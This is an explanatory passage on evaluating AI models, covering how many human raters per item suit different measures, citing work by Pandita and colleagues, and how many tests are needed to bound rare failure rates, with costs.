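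The best number of raters per item depended on the measure. For accuracy on the social media comments, one rating per comment was most efficient. In a set of 350 conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people, measuring how closely a model matched the full range of opinion took only 1,000 ratings in total, but with 100 raters per conversation. Measuring accuracy against the most common rating took 5,000, with 40 raters per conversation. Pandita and colleagues conclude that creators of evaluation datasets should consider using more than the usual three to five raters per item. A small project measuring an ordinary win rate can still do better by spreading its judgments over many prompts and people.

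Rare failures are the most expensive to rule out. If a model passes all n random tests, the project can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, which would cost $3,900 at $1.30 per judgment. Targeted tests are cheaper. If a dangerous situation arises in 1 prompt in 1,000, the project can write 100 prompts about that situation and check the answers for $130. If the model handles all of them safely, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 3%, which would mean fewer than 3 such failures per 100,000 ordinary requests. This estimate holds only if the 100 prompts resemble what users will write.
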